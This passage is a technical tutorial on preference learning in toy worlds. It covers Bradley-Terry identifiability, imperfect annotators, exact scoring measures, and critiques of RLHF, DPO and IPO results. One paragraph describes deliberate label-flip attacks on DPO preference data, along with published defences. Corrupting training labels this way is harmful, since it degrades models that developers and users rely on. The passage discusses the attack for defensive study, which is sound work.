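Worlds with the same mean can still have different amounts of noise on each pair. Utilities of 10.85, 0.85 and 0 for A, B and C also give a mean of 0.90, but B beats C only 70% of the time, while A loses to B about once in 22,000 comparisons. It seems better to report the win rate for every pair when there are few enough to list.

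### What the labels can identify

Suppose we add a fourth response, D, and the labels compare only A with B and C with D. However many labels there are, they determine only the utility gap between A and B and the gap between C and D. Adding 5 to the utilities of both C and D doesn't change the probability of any label, so the data can't show whether C is better than A. If we draw each response as a point and join every pair that the data compare, we can compare utilities only within a connected group of points.

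Not every pair needs a direct comparison. If the data compare A with B and B with C, the gap between A and C can be estimated by adding the A-B and B-C gaps. With 100 labels on each of those pairs, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.32. Comparing A with C directly 100 times gives a standard error of 0.31, which is only slightly lower because C wins so rarely that most of those labels add little information.

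*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that a connected set of comparisons still does not guarantee a finite maximum-likelihood fit, meaning finite utilities under which the observed labels are most probable. L. R. Ford gave the exact condition in 1957. For every split of the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten some response in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this as being able to get from any response to any other by following arrows drawn from winners to losers. When the condition holds, exactly one set of utilities fits best, up to a constant added to all of them.

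To see why, suppose that A and B have sometimes lost to each other but never to C. Raising the utilities of A and B by 1 keeps the gap between them the same and makes every label in which one of them beat C more probable. Each further increase improves the fit again, so there is no best finite answer. A single win for C would prevent this, because each increase would make that win less probable, and this would eventually outweigh the gains. *ChoiceRank* (2016) contains a proof along these lines. When the arrows connect everything, utilities that fit the data at least moderately well stay bounded, and the log-likelihood has a single peak.

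The condition doesn't require every pair to go both ways. Three labels are enough if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The best fit then gives all three responses the same utility, which is finite but wrong. (Here the cycle is an accident of noise. Preferences that really run in circles are a different problem.)

How often does the condition fail by chance? With only two responses it fails whenever the labels are unanimous. One label is always unanimous. If only A and B are compared, ten labels all go to A with probability $0.731^{10}$, or about 4%. Wider gaps make unanimity much more likely:

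| Number of labels | Gap 1 (better response wins 73.1%) | Gap 2 (88.1%) | Gap 4 (98.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 21% | 53% | 91% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 28% | 83% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 8% | 70% |
| 50 | below 0.1% | 0.2% | 40% |

A tabular learner must satisfy the condition for each prompt separately. With eight prompts and ten A-against-B labels for each, at least one prompt has unanimous labels about 30% of the time. For a single prompt with ten labels comparing A with B and ten comparing B with C, there is no finite fit 8.5% of the time. Adding ten labels that compare A with C cuts this to 2.4%, even though those ten are unanimous more than a quarter of the time.

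*Generalized Results* notes that one can check Ford's condition only after seeing the outcomes. Before then, one can only make failure unlikely by collecting enough comparisons and keeping the range of utilities small. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) bounds the risk of failure by replacing the arrows with a simpler random graph of undirected links, whose chance of being connected is known. Soft labels avoid the problem because each one counts as a fraction of a win in both directions, so any connected set of comparisons has a finite fit.

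All of this also applies to DPO with a tabular policy, where β times the log ratio replaces each utility. A later section describes what happens to the policy when no finite fit exists.

### Which pairs to draw

Kim and colleagues analyse how the distribution in step 2 affects DPO. For each response in the data, they compare its true winning probability, averaged over the opponents it meets, with the winning probability implied by the current policy. According to their theorem, a small step of gradient descent raises the response if the true probability is larger and lowers it if the implied probability is larger. The size of the change is proportional to the difference and to how often the response appears.

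At the start of training, every implied probability is one half. If all pairs in the world of A, B and C are equally common, the true probability of winning a comparison is 0.806 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.194 for C. The first step therefore raises A, lowers C by the same amount and leaves B unchanged.

In the lopsided data from the example by Gopalan and colleagues, nearly every comparison pairs B with C. A still wins 81% of its comparisons, but it appears in only 2 of every 102. The first step pushes B up about 37 times as hard as it pushes A.

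The theorem treats each response's log ratio as if it could move by itself, but probabilities have to sum to one. With a uniform reference policy, this constraint makes no difference to the first step. But if the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the large push on B from the same lopsided data takes probability away from A on the first step, even though A wins far more often than the policy implies.

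For a tabular policy with exact labels, this setback is temporary. Unlike in the one-parameter example, the distribution of pairs affects only how quickly training reaches the known optimum. With sampled labels, the distribution also affects the size of the errors.

Kim and colleagues also study best-of-K sampling, which draws K responses, keeps the best and compares it with one more independent draw. With K = 4 and a uniform policy over A, B and C, this would give the following pairs, after removing comparisons of a response with itself.

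| Pair | Two independent draws | Best of four against one draw |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 33% | 49% |
| A and C | 33% | 41% |
| B and C | 33% | 10% |

This gives more information about the best response and less about the order of the others. Whether that is useful depends on what the experiment is meant to measure.

Their analysis of best-of-K sampling uses a separate toy world, in which a response is a single number whose utility falls with the square of its distance from a target. With best-of-K sampling, the upper bound on the gradients and the curvature of the loss both grow with the policy's distance from the target. Larger gradients and sharper curvature usually make optimisation easier, but a higher upper bound doesn't guarantee larger gradients. Close to the target, their approximations imply that the curvature is at least a quarter lower than with two independent draws, so the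 method seems most useful early in training. Kim and colleagues also tried a related approach on an 8-billion-parameter language model, replacing the chosen responses with the best of several new samples according to a reward model. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against ordinary DPO after one round and 58.6% after two.

### Annotators who err, skip or call ties

Bradley-Terry noise is only one kind of human imperfection. *B-Pref* (2021), an early benchmark for reinforcement learning from comparisons of short clips of behaviour, starts with a perfectly rational simulated teacher and then adds several imperfect ones, on the grounds that testing only with the ideal teacher is unrealistic. *RIME* (2024) compactly defines most of these imperfect teachers, which are easy to try on A, B and C.

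The "mistake" teacher flips each label with probability ε, which turns a win rate of $p$ into $\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$. This may look like another way to raise the temperature, but the errors fall in different places:

| Labelling rule | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, $T = 1$ | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.781 |
| Bradley-Terry, rescaled to a mean of 0.9 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.975 | 0.900 |
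| Bradley-Terry, $T = 1$, 10% flips | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.805 | 0.725 |
| Ideal annotator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal annotator, 10% flips | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The second and last rules have the same average accuracy. Under Bradley-Terry, though, most errors involve close pairs, while the flips are just as likely to mislabel a pair that is far apart as a close one.

Flips also violate the model DPO assumes. In the third row, the win rates imply utility gaps of 0.776 between A and B, 0.776 between B and C, and 1.416 between A and C. The first two gaps add up to 1.552, not 1.416, so no three utilities can produce all three win rates. With equal counts for each pair, the best fit puts neighbouring responses 0.736 apart. At β = 1, DPO then gives A a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.67, and more labels won't correct this.

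Deliberate flips can do more damage than random ones. Say A has won 73 of 100 comparisons with B. Flipping 24 labels at random leaves A with about 62 wins, but an attacker who flips 24 of A's wins leaves it with 49. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) designs defences against this kind of attack. They use the fact that in a log-linear policy, flipping a label shifts its contribution to the gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features. This shift stays the same throughout training, so one can compute in advance which flips would be most harmful. In a tabular policy all the shifts are equally large, so a toy world needs shared features to test such a defence properly.

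The "equal" teacher calls a tie when two options are close and records it as a label of (0.5, 0.5). With an otherwise ideal annotator who calls a tie for any gap below 1.5, A ties with B, B ties with C, and A always beats C. The fit is finite because each tie counts as half a win for each response. It puts neighbouring responses about 0.76 apart, so the comparison between A and C is enough to recover the right order.

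The "skip" teacher does not compare two options that are both poor. With a threshold of 1.5, it skips B against C and answers the other two questions. The remaining win rates are still correct, so skipping reduces the data's coverage but not its accuracy. Which pairs are skipped also depends on the overall level of the utilities, because adding 10 to every utility would stop the teacher from skipping anything.

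The "myopic" teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. Suppose one clip earns rewards of 3, 0 and 0 and another earns 0, 0 and 2. The first has the higher total. If each step back halves the weight, the weighted totals are 0.75 and 2, so the teacher prefers the second clip. A response that is only an index has no steps to weight, so testing this error requires responses with several steps.

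### Labels with ratings

An annotator can also report how much better the winner is. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add such a rating gap to each comparison. One of their methods assumes that the reported gap $g$ is the true gap plus Gaussian noise with variance $V$, independent of who won. The loss for one comparison is then

$$-\log \sigma(d) \;+\; \frac{(g - d)^2}{2V}$$

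where $d$ is β times the difference in log ratios between the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is the DPO loss. In a toy world, one draws the winner as before and then draws $g$ from a normal distribution centred on the chosen response's utility minus the rejected one's. When B beats A, that centre is −1, so the rating will often contradict the label.

If the noise in the ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5, one rating of A against B gives about as much information about the gap as 20 ordinary labels. The rating also guarantees a finite fit. If A wins a single comparison and the reported gap is exactly 1, the loss is smallest at $d = 1.06$, whereas the DPO term alone would increase $d$ without limit.

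The advantage grows with the range of utilities. Known guarantees for learning from winners alone get exponentially worse as that range increases, and Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings avoid this. Their result fits the table of unanimous labels above. When the gap in utility between two responses is wide, the worse one almost never wins, so the labels give little information about the size of the gap. In tests on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of their three methods had higher average win rates than DPO.

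Viano and colleagues motivate their work partly by pointing out that an ordinary label can't show whether both responses were good or both were bad. A rating gap can't either, since utilities of 9 and 8 have the same gap as 2 and 1, so each response would need its own rating.

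## Scoring an objective against the known best policy

In a finite world, a trained policy is a short table of probabilities. Every score is a sum of a few terms, so computing it doesn't require sampling responses or having a judge grade them. However, several scores are reasonable, and they can rank two policies differently.

### Six exact measures

These are the definitions for a single prompt. With several prompts, we average each measure over them.

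- The probability on the best response is $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the response with the highest utility.
- Expected true utility is $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,u(x,y)$.
- The KL divergence from the reference policy is the one defined earlier.
- Regret is the penalised objective at the known optimum minus the penalised objective at the trained policy. It equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, so it can't be negative.
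- The win rate is the chance that a response from the trained policy beats one from the reference: $\sum_{y,y'} \pi(y \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,\sigma(u(x,y) - u(x,y'))$.
- The mass on unseen responses is the total probability of the responses that appear in no comparison for that prompt.

Here are the first four for two policies in the world of A, B and C, with a uniform reference and β = 1. The last two rows are for comparison.

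| Policy | A (best) | B | C | Expected utility | KL from reference | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 0.275 | 0.034 |
| Policy 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 0.353 | 0.212 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.099 | 0.408 |
| Known optimum | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.266 | 0 |

Policy 2 gives the best response more often, but Policy 1 has the higher expected utility, because Policy 2 gives the worst response a quarter of the time.

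Expected utility and regret can also rank policies differently. "Always A" has the highest expected utility in the table but also the largest regret. A regret figure means little without its β, since at β = 0.1 the regret of "Always A" is practically zero, while Policy 1's is 0.368.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares methods by a different gap, the highest possible expected utility minus the policy's own, with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. By that measure, even the known best policy falls short by 0.425. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* uses penalised utility instead, because both RLHF and DPO were designed to maximise it. That seems the right choice for testing whether an objective achieves what it was designed to do. Expected utility is still worth reporting alongside it,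 since a user of the model never sees the penalty.

Win rate is the closest of the six to what language-model benchmarks report. It has a ceiling because the labels are noisy, so even "always A" beats the uniform reference only 70.4% of the time. It also understates large differences in utility. If A, B and C had utilities of 10, 1 and 0, a policy that gives A 20% of the time and C otherwise would have an expected utility of 2, twice that of "always B", but a lower win rate (0.372 against 0.410).

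The probability mass a policy puts on unseen responses is zero when the data cover every response. When they don't, it should be compared with the mass the known optimum puts on the same responses, since an unseen response may be good.

### From utility table to score

A complete test goes like this.

1. Write down the utility table, the reference policy and the labelling rule. To reach a conclusion about more than one table, draw many, and set some aside for tuning.
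2. Choose the β for scoring. Compute the known optimum, its score and the regret of the untrained reference. In the world of A, B and C at β = 1, that regret is 0.309, and a method that can't get below it has achieved nothing.
3. Generate the labels. Start with exact soft labels, then draw sets of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. Every method gets the same sets.
4. Tune every method on the tuning tables with the same number of trials, varying the learning rate, the number of steps and the method's own strength parameter. Keep the settings with the lowest regret.
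5. Train on the test tables with several random seeds. Use separate seeds for the labels and for the starting weights, so that it's possible to tell which of them causes the variation.
6. Read the probabilities off the logits and compute all six measures.
7. Average over seeds within each table, then compute the mean and standard error across tables. Compare two methods by their difference on the same table.
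8. Repeat from step 2 for other values of β, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 3.

Step 4 tunes the strength parameter. DPO's β need not equal the β used for scoring, despite the shared name, as the earlier example of labels at temperature 0.5 showed. Other losses have strength parameters on different scales, so giving every method the same number would favour whichever one it happened to suit. It's also useful to run DPO with the two β values equal, to test whether it solves the problem from which Rafailov and colleagues derived it.

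### A check that both methods must pass

With Bradley-Terry labels, every pair covered, unlimited data and a tabular policy, reward-model-based RLHF and DPO must both reach the known optimum. This case should come before any comparison because its answer is certain.

With exact soft labels, the loss on a pair $(y, y')$ is smallest when the learner's gap $d$ equals the true utility gap. For the reward model, $d$ is $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. Setting $r = u$ minimizes the loss on every pair, so the fitted reward must be $u$ plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the closed form, which gives $\pi^*$. For DPO, $d$ is $\beta(\rho_\theta(y) - \rho_\theta(y'))$. A tabular policy can match every gap, so $\beta\rho_\theta(y) = u(x,y) + c$ for all responses. Therefore $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$, which is also $\pi^*$.

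*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves the same result whenever the reward class contains the true utilities and the policy class contains the known best policy.

If either method misses the optimum here, the code has a bug or training stopped too early. A uniform reference and β = 1 would hide some of the likeliest bugs, so it's better to use something lopsided. With reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and β = 0.5, several common mistakes in DPO code each have a recognisable result:

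| DPO code | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.660 | 0.268 | 0.072 |
| Omits the reference policy | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Omits β | 0.343 | 0.379 | 0.279 |
| Swaps chosen and rejected | 0.003 | 0.063 | 0.934 |

A stricter version of the check uses a finite set of sampled labels. Each reward table corresponds to exactly one policy, up to a constant per prompt, so the two methods minimise the same function written in different variables. Given the same labels and the same β, they should return the same policy, as long as a finite fit exists. Sampling error will make that policy differ from the known optimum.

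### A policy class that is too small

Once the check has passed, we can relax one condition at a time. The tabular policy is the natural first choice, since no language model has a separate free parameter for every response.

Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy ended up worse than its reference because the data contained far too many comparisons of B with C. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* has a counterexample in which every pair is equally common. Give A and B a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, with a uniform reference. The policy has a single number $a$, which sets the logits:

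$$\text{A}: a, \qquad \text{B}: -a, \qquad \text{C}: 0$$

A and B split their comparisons evenly, which favours $a = 0$. Each beats C 73% of the time. A's wins over C favour raising $a$, and B's favour lowering it by the same amount. These effects cancel, so DPO stays at the uniform policy. Making A and B better or changing β makes no difference.

RLHF with an accurate reward model does better. The policy can't make C less likely relative to both A and B, but it can make C very unlikely by making B unlikely too. At β = 0.1, the scores on the penalised objective are as follows.

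| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| DPO, one parameter (uniform) | 0.667 |
| RLHF, one parameter (nearly always A, or equally well nearly always B) | 0.890 |
| Known optimum, tabular (A and B half the time each) | 0.959 |

The gap depends on β. When β is above 1/3, the uniform policy is the best one-parameter policy, and the two methods agree. A test only at β = 1 would therefore show no difference between them.

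Fresh data does not always help. Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy during training and gets labels for them. The paper considers a version with a sampler called PILAF, which chooses pairs so that the DPO gradient approximately follows the gradient of the true objective. The approximation gets worse when the utilities are large and the policy fits them badly. With utilities of 12, 12 and 0, β = 1 and $a$ limited to between −2 and 2, online DPO also stays at the uniform policy, which scores 8. The policy at either end of the allowed range scores 9.93.

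### A reward class that is too small

The same three responses give the opposite result if the policy is tabular and the reward model is restricted instead, so that the reward for C is always halfway between the rewards for A and B. By the same symmetry, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. RLHF then has no reward differences to optimise and returns the reference policy, which scores 0.667 at β = 0.1, while DPO reaches the known optimum and scores 0.959.

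Nika and colleagues find a similar asymmetry in their bounds. If the best available reward function is off by at most ε on any response, their bound for RLHF includes an extra 2ε that more data can't remove. For DPO, the corresponding term also shrinks as β gets smaller, but a smaller β requires more labels.

When both classes are too small, the result depends on how they relate. If the reward model can express exactly the same utility gaps as the policy, RLHF and DPO fit the same thing and perform equally well. Online DPO can beat both in this case. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives an example with utilities of 24, 12 and 0, the one-parameter policy above and β = 1. Training on a fixed dataset stops at about $a = 0.76$, for a score of 15.6. Online DPO increasingly compares responses that the current policy favours, and it pushes $a$ to its limit of 2, for a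 score of 20.3.

For cases where one class is strictly larger than the other, the paper constructs some examples in which RLHF wins and others in which DPO wins. Some of these are less informative than they sound. In one, RLHF does worse than DPO despite having the richer reward class, but the difference in score is about 0.000005. That is enough for a proof, which needs only a strict inequality, but too small to count as a win in an experiment. In another, RLHF wins with a reward class that contains a single function, so it has no reward to learn.

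The paper also tests the main cases on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. It takes prompts from a safety dataset and uses an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which the paper attributes to how weak the reward model was.

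These results go in the direction the theory predicts, but the evidence is fairly thin. The experiments used three seeds and little tuning, and replaced PPO with a regression loss for stability. Freezing layers also makes a policy less flexible, but the policy may still be able to reach the known optimum. In a toy world, one can check this directly by searching for the best policy in the class and computing its regret.

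### Limited data

Sampled labels add an error that shrinks as their number $n$ grows. Nika and colleagues ask how fast it shrinks for each method. They assume Bradley-Terry labels, rewards between 0 and 1 that are linear in $d_R$ features, log-linear policies with $d_P$ features, and perfect optimisation. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a term for the effect of the KL penalty, the shortfall in expected utility is of order

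$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ for RLHF}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ for DPO.}$$

For ten features on both sides and β = 0.1, the formulas give:

| Labels | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

RLHF looks better when the amount of data $n$ is below $d/\beta^2$, and DPO looks better above it. RLHF can also set $\beta$ close to zero to avoid the error that the penalty adds, whereas DPO's error grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. The best compromise for DPO is a $\beta$ of about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. Both errors then fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and which method does better depends on whether the reward or the policy needs more features.

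This crossover does not occur in a tabular world. As the stricter check showed, the two methods return the same policy there from the same labels at the same β, so their errors are identical at every sample size. The rates are worst-case bounds from two separate analyses, and at most one of them can be tight in such a world. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* likewise reports that the two methods need the same amount of data when linear rewards and log-linear policies share their features.

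To get a real difference, that paper uses responses made of two tokens. The true reward depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features of the first token, and a reward model can exploit this. A policy can't do so as easily because it generates the first token before the second, so its probabilities for the first must also reflect how good the likely continuations are. The value of those continuations depends on the reference policy and can involve all $d$ features. The paper proves an error of order $k \log d / n$ for the reward model and at least $d/n$ for DPO. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, DPO's error would be about 14 times as large, constants aside.

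However, the proof fixes the weights for the second token at their true values, and the reward model gets the good rate only from an estimator that is given the number of features that matter and searches for the best set of that size. The paper also analyses a more practical estimator, which penalises large weights and has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. But the lower bound for DPO applies only once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, and at that size this guarantee is weaker than $d/n$. So the proof doesn't establish that the practical estimator has an advantage over DPO.

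The experiments are consistent with this. On GPT-2 Large with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model did better than the reward implied by DPO as the data became scarcer.

### The assumption that DPO is said to hide

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that the two methods agree only if the known optimum gives every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. In terms of the reference policy, the condition is

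$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \;>\; -\,\frac{u(x,y_w) - u(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

This condition fails in the earlier example with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and β = 1. For A against B, the left side is −1.10 and the right side is −1, and the known optimum makes B more probable than A.

According to a theorem by Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF then have different objectives. Their counterexample starts from the known optimum and shifts some probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. This lowers the DPO loss, so the known optimum can't be the policy that minimizes it.

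But their calculation counts only the labels where the better response wins. B also wins some of its comparisons with A, and the shift raises the loss on those labels. As in the first worked example of the DPO loss, pushing the gap past its true value raises the average loss on the pair. Whether or not the condition on the reference policy holds, the shift lowers the loss if the calculation leaves out B's wins, and the known optimum minimises the loss if the calculation includes them.

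The basic check settles the question for a tabular world, where DPO with exact labels reaches the known optimum. DPO's derivation never uses the sign of $\log(\pi^*(y_w \mid x)/\pi^*(y_l \mid x))$, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid without the assumption.

They are right, though, that a policy can improve on its reference and still prefer the worse of two responses. They call the set of such policies the "undesirable solution space", and in this example it contains the known optimum. Their criticism is of the penalised objective, so it applies to RLHF as much as to DPO. Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a reward for preferring the chosen response, weighted by γ, and so aims at a different policy. Scoring it by regret against the usual optimum would penalise it for working as designed, so expected utility would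 be a fairer measure.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of preference pairs violate the condition. But their reward scores are probably not on the scale that the condition requires, because the average reward gap in their data is about 0.02, at which Bradley-Terry annotators would pick the better response only 50.5% of the time. Part of the spread in log probability between responses may also reflect length, since each added token lowers the log probability of the whole response.

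The paper's method scored 26.6% on a length-controlled benchmark, against 25.1% for DPO. The lead was much larger, 27.6% against 17.2%, when the reference model was first trained on rejected responses from a fifth of the data. Neither comparison included a model trained by RLHF with a reward model, so these results can't show that DPO and RLHF lead to different outcomes.

The counterexample accurately describes one common situation, in which a preference dataset has only one label for each pair. The losing response then never wins, so DPO has no finite optimum, whether or not the reference policy meets the condition.

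## When the labels never disagree

Suppose A beat B in every comparison of the two in a dataset. Then no finite value of $h = \rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)$, the difference between the two log ratios, minimizes the DPO loss. The loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so training keeps pushing B's probability towards zero.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues isolated this failure in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinite utility gap over the loser. The closed form for the best policy divides this gap by β, but the result is still infinite for any β. The loser therefore ends up with zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is meant to be.

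β does affect how long this takes, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, point out. With a uniform reference over A and B, and plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, A reaches a probability of 0.99 after about 5,100 steps at β = 1 and about 123,000 steps at β = 2.

The labels can all agree even when the true preference isn't one-sided. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that wins 80% of the time but wins all of the few comparisons in the data. Suppose we draw one Bradley-Terry label for each of the three pairs in the world of A, B and C. The labels rank the responses consistently 87% of the time, and DPO then ends up always giving the top one, which is A in 64% of draws, B in 20% and C in 3%. In the other 13%, the labels form a cycle and DPO stays at the uniform policy. At β = 1, the trained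 policy scores 0.65 on average, against 1.00 for the untrained reference.

### The IPO loss

To fix this, Azar and colleagues define a family of objectives based on win probabilities:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \sum_y \pi(y)\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here μ is the distribution that opponents are drawn from, τ has the same role as β, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the labels follow Bradley-Terry, then Ψ turns each win probability back into a utility gap, and the objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. But log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 0.990 to 0.996 counts for about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.73, and a probability of 1 has infinite log-odds.

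IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, the identity function that gives the method its name. Each response then has an average win rate $g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}[P(y \succ y')]$ in place of its utility, and this can't leave the range from 0 to 1. The closed form still applies, with $g$ for $u$ and τ for β, so the best policy satisfies

$$\rho^*(y) - \rho^*(y') = \frac{g(y) - g(y')}{\tau}$$

IPO fits these equations by least squares. Nobody observes $g$, but single labels can stand in for it. Azar and colleagues prove that if both responses come independently from μ, one can replace $g(y) - g(y')$ with 1 when $y$ wins and 0 when it loses, and the loss changes only by a constant. Each label counts twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the target for $h$ is 1/τ. With the loser first, the gap is $-h$ and the target is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

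$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(h - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so we can drop it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

A pair's loss is smallest when its log-ratio gap is 1/(2τ) and rises on both sides, so training repeatedly on the same label doesn't push the gap past that point.

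When A always beats B and the reference is uniform, A's final probability under IPO is σ(1/(2τ)):

| τ (for DPO, β) | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.512 |

### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues compared the two losses on problems with no prompt, which they call bandits. The main problems have three responses, called A, B and C here, and use a tabular policy. The researchers trained the policy for 18,000 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01, drawing batches of nine labels with replacement. They ran each setting with 10 seeds, and the results barely varied.

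In the first experiment, the data consist of three labels: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. DPO's learning curves went to "always A" at every τ tested, while IPO's levelled off short of that when τ was large. With a uniform reference, IPO's target is a log-probability gap of 1/(2τ) for each pair. The three pairs can't all have that gap, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. IPO should therefore level off at the least-squares compromise, which puts neighbouring responses 1/(3τ) apart.

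| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, any β | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| IPO, τ = 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 0.448 | 0.321 | 0.230 |

The second experiment is about a response, C, that never wins. According to the paper, DPO drives C's probability to zero at every τ, while under IPO it depends on τ. But the printed dataset has only two labels, A beats B and B beats A. C appears in neither, so neither loss changes its logit, and the reported curves can't come from these labels. The dataset is probably misprinted. Adding one win for B over C produces the pattern in the text. DPO then sends C's probability to zero at any β, while IPO leaves it at 0.233 for τ = 1, 0.155 for τ = 0.5 and 0.003 for τ = 0.1.

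Azar and colleagues expect this failure to be much more common in real data than the first one. When there are many possible responses and few labels, plenty of responses will appear once and lose.

The last experiment has four responses with the following win rates, which include a cycle among the first three.

| Chance that the row beats the column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | – | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
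| Response 2 | 0.01 | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Response 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
| Response 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – |

The paper reports that at τ = 0.1 IPO favours response 4, which beats every other response, while DPO favours response 1 because of its 99% win rate over response 2. The DPO result is hard to reproduce by calculation. If all pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit must match each response's total wins, so it ranks the responses by their row sums in the matrix of win rates, which are 2.25 for response 4 and 1.49 for response 1. With a uniform reference, DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 therefore gives response 4 more than 99.9% of the probability. DPO could favour response 1 if comparisons of 1 with 2 heavily outnumbered the rest, but the paper mentions no such imbalance.

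The first experiment is sound, and the two-response calculation supports it. The other two are weaker evidence than they look.

### How much of the problem is too few labels?

If the true preference is noisy, the infinite gap comes from the sample and goes away with more data. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves that when every win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, DPO's optimum moves from "always the best response" to the reference policy as β grows, just as IPO's does. Hu, He and Wipf also reran the three-response bandit with noisy preferences, under which A beats B two times in three. With a strength parameter of 0.00001, both losses led to "always A", as expected when there is almost no penalty.

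Hu and colleagues add that the guarantee fails when a dataset has one label per prompt, as some public preference datasets do. DPO's optimum then doesn't depend on the reference policy.

When labels are plentiful, IPO's bounded target can keep it from reaching the optimum. With exact soft labels in the world of A, B and C, DPO reaches the known optimum, but IPO at τ = 1 stops at probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, a regret of 0.188 at β = 1. Setting τ = 0.204 removes the regret, but only because the utilities 2, 1 and 0 are evenly spaced. If the utilities are 10, 1 and 0, their gaps are 9 and 1, while the gaps in average win rate are 0.42 and 0.15. No τ can make these match, because τ scales both win-rate gaps by the same factor.

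Stopping DPO early also keeps the gap finite. In the first bandit experiment, symmetry keeps B's logit fixed under both losses while A's rises and C's falls by the same amount, so DPO passes through the policies at which IPO would stop. With plain gradient descent at β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, DPO reaches IPO's policy for τ = 0.5 after about 270 steps. Over random draws of three noisy labels, this policy scores 1.14 on average at β = 1, compared with 0.65 for DPO trained to convergence. However, the DPO loss doesn't determine when to stop. The right step depends on the learning rate and the optimiser, so one needs held-out labels to find it.

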